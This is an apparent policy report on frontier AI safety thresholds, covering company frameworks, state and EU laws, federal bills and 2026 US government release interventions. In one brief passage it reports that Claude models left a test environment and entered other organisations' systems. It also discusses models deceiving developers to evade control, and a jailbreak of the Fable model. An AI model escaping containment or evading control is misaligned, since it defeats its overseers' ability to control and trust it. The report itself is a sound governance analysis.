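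A could instead promise to delay as long as B does and to release as soon as B releases. B would then get 6 from waiting and 2 from an immediate race, so it would wait. This works only if B believes that A won't release first to get the 8, and if A can see what B is doing.

Whether B gains by cheating depends heavily on how long A takes to notice. Suppose B's payoff is 2 if A responds at once and rises by 2 for each month that A doesn't notice, up to 8 after the full three months. If A notices after one month, B gets 4 and would have done better to wait. If A takes more than two months, B gets over 6 and does better by cheating than by waiting.

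Outsiders can easily see when a company releases a model publicly, but it is much harder for them to see whether the company is using a model internally, how hard its testers tried, or how well its safeguards work. Conditional promises should therefore work better for launch dates than for most of what happens before a launch.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic makes two conditional promises to delay, which apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

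Each promise requires clear or strong evidence about rivals, but Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. When it is unsure, the company is generally free to proceed. A single reckless competitor is also enough to release it from the second promise.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to let it reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

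OpenAI therefore keeps its safeguards unless a rival's conduct justifies less, while Anthropic promises its strictest standard only if rivals' conduct permits it. OpenAI's default is safer when nobody knows what rivals are doing. But requiring a company to stay ahead of the most careless developer lets that developer set the minimum. If a rival's safeguards stop almost nobody, OpenAI could satisfy that part of the clause with safeguards that stop slightly more people, and only its own judgement about overall risk would require anything better.

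#### Adding a penalty

A penalty for releasing early can make waiting the better choice for A even if A doesn't trust B. In the example, any penalty above 2 is enough. With a penalty of 3, a company that releases while its rival waits earns 5, when waiting would have earned it 6. A company that releases when its rival also releases gets minus 1, when waiting would have left it with 0. Each company therefore delays, whatever the other does. If the enforcer catches only half of the offenders, the penalty has to exceed 4. It also has to apply to both companies, because if only A faced a penalty, B could still release early and take the market.

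A penalty for breaking a promise can come from a court, a contract or customers who leave. If the promise was public, the embarrassment of breaking it is also a small penalty, but it is unlikely to outweigh billions of dollars.

The table covers only the two companies. If public anger were milder, so that releasing together earned each company 6, the same as waiting, they would gain nothing from a mutual promise to delay, however much harm outsiders suffered. Conditional promises can stop companies from racing to a result they themselves dislike, but cannot make them count harm to other people, which is the main thing a risk threshold is supposed to limit.

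### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress leaves the company much to interpret, even though it contains a number. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For the second condition, it must "observe or expect" that the rate of progress in overall capabilities has doubled, compared with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended rate it saw before AI helped much. It must also be plausible that automated research explains a large part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even more acceleration.

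Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, a ninefold gain overall. At double that pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

In 2026 it became hard to tell whether this had happened. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The evaluator METR, which had read the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) quotes a line from the private report that is less confident than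 the public version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

The next steps came within days of one another. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces them through successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus:

- **2 November:** Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **6 November:** Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that it already had. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the private evidence.
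- **9 November:** The safety documentation for Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, stated that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- **10 November:** An amended prospectus announced that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall pace of progress, and not on anything it had observed in current models.

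The last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Acting on a forecast is also more cautious. Acceleration shows up in benchmarks only after the research that caused it is finished, so a company that waited for certainty would always act late. Anthropic did not use the wording of its threshold to keep saying "not yet", though it could have.

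Outsiders still cannot check the judgement. The filing does not specify which future models it means, how much acceleration the company expects, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but it leaves the public with a conclusion and little of the evidence for it. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, so anyone who did not read securities filings could easily have missed the disclosure.

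Anthropic also largely decides the consequences. Its plan at this threshold includes ambitious research on security, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and AI systems that search those logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, but no automatic pause. Its promise to delay might apply, because it covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but only if the company also has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

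### Learning or retreat?

A company can revise its safety policy without breaking a promise. Nobody had written such a policy before 2023, and a company that never changed its tests would soon be using outdated ones on new models. Anthropic (2026) described the third version of its policy as based on more than two years' experience of what had and had not worked.

Some of the company's earlier revisions loosened the rules but are still good examples of learning. In October 2024 it began doing full assessments every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between its tests and the threshold, saying that the science could not support such a precise figure. Both changes concerned the test method, and specialists could debate whether the reasons were correct.

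The central change in version 3 was to what Anthropic would do about the same dangers. It made this change because it expected competitors to behave badly, not because it had found that the dangers were smaller or the old safeguards unnecessary. To its credit, Anthropic said so openly and before any particular release depended on the change. But the change was still a retreat, and better evidence about models would not show whether it was right.

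The timing of revisions also matters. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which they could do more easily with a clever prompt than by stealing the model. The argument may well be sound, but a company that changes a requirement a week before having to meet it should expect suspicion. The same goes for the July 2026 revision of the acceleration threshold, which took effect a week before the date that the August risk report covered. Under the revision, the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays at its old pace. xAI's deletion looks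 worse than either change, since it came after a model had exceeded the draft thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, revisions that weaken the industry's commitments have often lacked a clear justification.

Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its safety policy with the reasons for them, which at least lets outsiders scrutinize the changes. A company could go further by applying both the old and new versions of its policy to its next model and publishing both results. If both versions lead to the same decision, the revision probably did the public little harm. If the old version would have delayed the release, the company would have to defend the additional risk directly rather than describe the change as an improvement in its methods.

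## What do laws require, and who sets the thresholds under them?

Several governments have made voluntary safety frameworks a legal requirement. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) are in force as of December 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

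These laws mostly require a company to write a framework, disclose it and follow it, but the company still chooses its own thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a consensus emerging on this approach even as the US government grows more hostile to state regulation of AI.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
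|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations, or chosen by the European Commission | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Harm in question | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as California |
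| Who writes the thresholds | Company, within the code's terms | Company | Company |
| Who picks the test method | Company, to a "state of the art" standard | Company | Company |
| Can government stop a release? | It can restrict or withdraw a model, but releases need no prior approval | No | No, apart from a filing requirement |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
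| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

### California: fifty deaths, but how likely?

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The legislature found that leading companies already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. The law, as archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), requires each large developer to publish a framework on ten topics, including how it defines its capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of using a model internally. For most of these topics, the company must describe only how it "approaches" them, so a company that seldom hired outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

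The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

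This definition is about half of a risk threshold, because the legislature fixed how severe the harm must be but described how likely it must be only with the word "material". The definition determines only what the company has to assess and write about. A company could conclude that its model poses a catastrophic risk, publish that conclusion and release the model anyway without breaking SB 53, as long as its own framework allowed the release.

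Some of the drafting is better than what companies have written for themselves. The definition excludes information that people can already find in a similar form somewhere other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse a model's advice on weapons by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. The words "single incident" are less helpful. If a model carried out 1,000 unrelated thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but none of the thefts would meet the definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a later federal draft dropped "single incident".

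A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them, but it can do so on the day of release, which leaves nobody time to object beforehand. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

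Most reportable incidents involve actual death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk. In 2026, Claude models left a test environment and entered other organisations' systems. A company would probably not have to report incidents like these if nobody was hurt, the damage was limited and the model had not deceived anyone. The federal draft that the Future of Privacy Forum examined would have made some incidents reportable even if they caused no injury or loss.

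#### The first year

Supporters of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. In a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. The law is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know. Bommasani and colleagues recommended the same "trust but verify" approach to California in 2025.

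A year after the law passed, verification is still unfinished. Singer and colleagues consider it unsettled which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They want California to become better able to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They still call the law a "critical first step", and it has already inspired the New York and Illinois laws. Some of the study's contributors are closely involved in the field, having since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

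There is little public data to check their judgement against. The Office of Emergency Services' first summary of incidents and the Attorney General's first report on whistleblowers are not due until January 2027. For now, the clearest effect of SB 53 is that large developers have to publish frameworks, which most of them were doing already.

### New York drops a ban

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It barred large developers from deploying a model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have applied that standard to a release even if the company's own framework allowed it.

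Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The criticism was fair, because nobody had said how much risk was unreasonable. The amendments of March 2026 removed the ban instead of making it more specific, and brought the law close to California's.

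Legislators also dropped the third-party audits in earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Maximum penalties fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

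The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, is still stricter than California's law in places. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their framework. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law at the developers' expense, and the office can write rules, including ones that require more reporting.

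In New York, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement, much like a licence, to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but not how dangerous the model is. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year.

### How much further does Europe go?

The EU's AI Act is the best candidate for an exception to the pattern. It applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". The Act defines this broadly, as risk that comes from the most capable models and significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition covers far more kinds of harm than California's, but it is much less precise about how severe the harm must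 be because it sets no threshold for deaths or monetary damage.

Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect them from theft. The duty to mitigate matters most here, because a company that followed a framework could still be in breach if the framework left a serious risk unaddressed.

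The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Its safety chapter takes a developer through a fixed process:

1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. Analyse each risk, using model evaluations as well as other evidence.
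3. Compare the results with risk tiers that the company has defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.
4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty.
5. Go ahead only if it is. Otherwise, add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

The code also constrains the test method. Testers must elicit as much from the model as a realistic attacker could, and companies must normally bring in independent external evaluators. Companies can go without them if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search and find nobody qualified.

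But the company still defines the tiers. Suppose one developer sets its biological tier at a model that helps novices complete three of five laboratory tasks, and another sets it at all five. Both tiers are measurable, and the code's wording gives no basis for choosing between them. The Commission's AI Office can challenge a tier it thinks is too lax, a power California's officials lack. Europe's rules on test methods are considerably tighter than its rules on thresholds.

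The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

### Computing power as a legal trigger

All three laws use the computing power that went into training as a first filter, to decide which models they cover.

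Under SB 53, a good trigger for legal duties should be simple, let companies determine before training whether they are covered, and allow outsiders to verify the answer. Computing power does well on the first two criteria because developers budget for it in advance, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. A capability test would be closer to what lawmakers care about, but a company would learn only after training that the law had applied to it all along.

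The main problem is that the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient annually, and a developer needs 10^26 operations today for a model that can help design a pathogen. A year later, another developer could match it with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American trigger. After three years, an equally dangerous model would take about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below the European trigger too.

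The EU has a partial remedy. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are comparable, and a developer above that threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. SB 53 has no such override, though the legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

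California's revenue trigger widens this gap deliberately. A State Assembly committee added it in July 2025 to avoid overburdening start-ups. The threshold began at $100 million and ended at $500 million. Developers below it must publish basic facts about their models, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they don't need a safety framework. The penalty clause in SB 53 covers only large developers, as does New York's main penalty clause.

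### When would a fine deter anyone?

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is greater than what it would gain by breaking the rule.

Suppose a hypothetical company has $20 billion in annual revenue. Its framework requires six weeks of testing before release, and skipping the tests would earn it an extra $40 million. The table shows how likely detection would have to be for each maximum penalty to deter the company from skipping the tests.

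| Maximum penalty | Amount | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | Cannot deter |
| New York before the amendments, later violation | $30 million | Cannot deter |
| 3% of turnover, as in the EU | $600 million | Above 6.7% |

A $1 million fine would leave the company $39 million better off even if it were certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught were one in five, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. A court might find several violations in one release, but it would have to find more than 40 and impose the maximum for each before California's penalty exceeded the $40 million gain.

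The chance that a violation is caught is probably well below 100%. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work is to assess or manage safety risks, which should help. But when the maximum fine is a fortieth of the gain from a violation, better detection can't make the violation unprofitable.

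A fixed fine is also a smaller share of revenue for larger companies. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.005% for the company in the example. A fine set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company, so it is usually the better deterrent for frontier developers.

The measure is imperfect, though, because it depends on this year's sales, while the gain from an early release may come later. An AI start-up with $1 billion in revenue would face a maximum fine of $30 million, less than the $40 million it could gain. A conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising could face a fine of billions for the same violation. Regulators may also fine companies less than the 3% maximum. A regulator that habitually imposed a tenth of it would need to catch the company in the example at least two times in three to deter it.

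Besides bringing a fine, a court's finding that a company had ignored its own safety framework could drive away customers, worry investors and help people who sue over later harm. For some companies, the resulting losses may be much larger than $1 million. But companies faced these risks before SB 53 and still weakened their promises.

A large developer can also change its framework instead of breaking it. SB 53 allows this and gives the developer 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. On that wording, a company could loosen a threshold, release the model the next day, and publish the change and its justification a month later. It would not face a fine unless it had misled the public.

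### Four proposals in Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups asked the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills under consideration by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic has circulated a fourth proposal.

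| | Who sets the thresholds | Who sets the test methods | Who runs the tests | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Mainly the company, since there is no binding federal standard | Regulator, through its evaluation regime | Independent organisations | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Regulator, when it grants or refuses approval | Regulator, through its evaluation regime | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
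| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block an unacceptably dangerous model |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress, for blocking a model | Probably the evaluators | Registered evaluators, whom the companies may pay | Government can block only for an imminent risk |

The FRONTIER Act is closest to the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. As introduced, it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also override some new state laws, as the Foundation for American Innovation noted. Trahan's revised version would keep stronger state laws in place,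 but Obernolte has not formally backed it. Under this bill, a regulator could block a model without stating in advance how much danger is too much.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December, would require approval before each release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as a formal version of what the Trump administration has already been doing case by case. The regulator would set a threshold in practice by granting or refusing approval, even if it never published one.

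The SAFE AI Act would move both decisions furthest from the companies. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government staff would test them before both internal use and public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, also lists civil penalties. The act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

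Anthropic's draft bill reuses California's figures to limit when the government could block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. SB 53 uses the same casualty figure only to help determine what a company writes in its reports.

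The difficulty is the word "imminent". A new model that could help someone make a virus may not endanger anybody right away, because a person still has to find it, decide to misuse it and do months of laboratory work. A government lawyer would struggle to call that danger imminent on the day before release, when blocking the model would do the most good. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft's proposals as sensible policies that the company had been advocating since June.

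Any of these proposals would also need staff to carry it out. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing an earlier blueprint for federal testing, noted that such a gate is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with releases. It also suggested that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new private market in assessors. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) put CAISI's funding at $15 million a year and proposed $100 million in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. With five developers, that would raise CAISI's budget per developer from $3 million to $20 million.

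### Do statutes age too quickly?

A common objection is that AI changes faster than legislatures can act. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Freedman would prefer competing private verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

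The objection is strong against technical details written into a statute. If a law had named a particular benchmark in 2024, companies would still be running it long after every new model had passed. Computing-power triggers have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Delays before a law takes effect make the problem worse. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, although the emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately.

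A legislature can set a law's aims and delegate the details, and existing laws do this to very different degrees. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure. New York's new office can write rules to implement the law and add reporting requirements, but the text gives it no clear power to set a safety threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

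In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress wants an agency to set thresholds for AI models, it will have to grant that power explicitly or expect companies to challenge the thresholds in court.

The objection applies much less to the value judgements in a law. A new kind of model can make a test useless within months, but it doesn't change how many deaths the public is willing to risk. Legislators could therefore set a tolerable likelihood of catastrophe in statute and let an agency revise the capability thresholds and tests that go with it. The EU, California and New York have all delegated the choice of tests or left it open, but none of them has set a tolerable likelihood in law.

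## What happened when the US government stepped into model releases in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government began deciding when customers could use particular frontier models, although Congress had passed no law for this purpose. President Trump ordered a voluntary review process on 2 June. Ten days later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and by the end of the month the White House had persuaded OpenAI to hold back another. The government had lifted both sets of limits by early July, but it has never published the threshold it applied in either case.

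| | Executive order, 2 June | Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Request to OpenAI, late June | Framework, 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A level of hacking ability, still to be set | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, with no level given | None published | Unpublished |
| Who applies it | Director of the National Security Agency | Commerce Secretary | Two White House offices | Unpublished |
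| Test | Classified benchmark, still to be built | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unpublished |
| Could the company know in advance? | Only if officials share it | No | Not from any published standard | Perhaps, if it takes part |
| Could the company contest the result? | It can decline to take part | It could apply for a licence, without published criteria | It could refuse and risk an export order | Unknown |

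### An order about hacking

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

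Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The government's access period comes before the release to those partners, so the public could wait longer than a month.

On paper, the order lets the government set both the capability threshold and the test method, which American state laws leave to the company. The order covers only hacking, so skill at designing biological viruses would apparently not bring a model under it. Developers also have no right to know the threshold, because officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

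The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join. Some people in the industry had the opposite worry, that voluntary review under the draft order could turn into licensing. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, and then shortened the 90-day review window. The signed order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

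### Ninety minutes to withdraw two models

At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reported that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, so it disabled both models for everyone.

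Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models (iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). He did not explain in the letter which capability created that risk or how much risk would be acceptable.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the trick essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It also said that government, private and internal testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a jailbreak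 that worked broadly.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. But if the company was right about the evidence, a developer reading the letter could not have told which of two very different thresholds Lutnick had in mind. One would block a model over a single narrow jailbreak. Probably no current frontier model could meet that threshold, because Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. The other would count only the marginal risk over existing models, and Fable might have passed it.

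Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at Commerce, defended the decision to a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI, the department's testing centre, was responsible for assessing models (S&P Global, 2026). He did not describe a test. The letter had not gone through an interagency review, and Kessler said the law did not require one. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the action by complaining to the White House about the models' safeguards.

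Four House members, two from each party, had already sent Lutnick twelve questions seeking the missing information (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They wanted to see the technical evaluations and to know whether Commerce had held every developer's models to the same standard. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before imposing the restriction, and what would persuade officials to lift it.

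On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, in which Lutnick found that appropriate safeguards were in place and noted Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards". He lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials. Other developers could therefore learn little from the case about how to avoid the same controls.

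#### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

The government's legal authority was also doubtful. US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether someone who types a question into Fable has received technology in this sense. The user gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology does not count as an export.

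Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The essay argues that this reply is unpersuasive because the rule on exports to foreigners inside the country exempts the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

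The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left little time for a ruling.

Export law was also poorly suited to the danger that Anthropic said officials had described. If a jailbreak made Fable dangerous, the danger did not depend on the user's nationality, but the letter barred Anthropic's own foreign engineers and still allowed the company to serve American criminals. The public lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign.

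### OpenAI agrees to wait

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when two White House offices asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 partners got access on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving customers one at a time.

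Officials cited security concerns and said they were still building a framework for testing new models. OpenAI was therefore waiting on a test method that was not yet official, and neither side published a threshold or a result. The company presented its cooperation as voluntary, but according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), it said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration then gave what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a "green light", and OpenAI released the models broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

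This was less disruptive than the action against Anthropic because nobody lost a tool they were already using. Some Mythos users, including some in allied countries, had relied on it to defend computer networks. A check before launch avoids that disruption, though the public still has to wait for the model.

### A framework the public cannot read

For a few weeks it looked as if the government might publish rules. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that officials and companies were negotiating release benchmarks and timelines, and who would get access at home and abroad. An announcement was possible within a week. At the end of July, however, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process and the definition of a frontier model among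 the open questions.

The White House finalised the framework in August but did not release it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The nonprofit also asked which organisations were trusted partners and what legal authority the government was relying on.

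On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found on its AI framework, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claimed exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government refused despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

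There is a good case for keeping part of the test method secret, because developers could train their models on the tasks in a published hacking benchmark, and attackers might learn from them. That reason does not apply to the threshold. An examiner can announce the pass mark without revealing the questions. A score on a secret test would mean little to outsiders, so the government would also have to describe the ability it represents, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. It could also publish who makes the decision, how long a review lasts and how a developer can appeal, since none of this would help a hacker.

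### Is this licensing?

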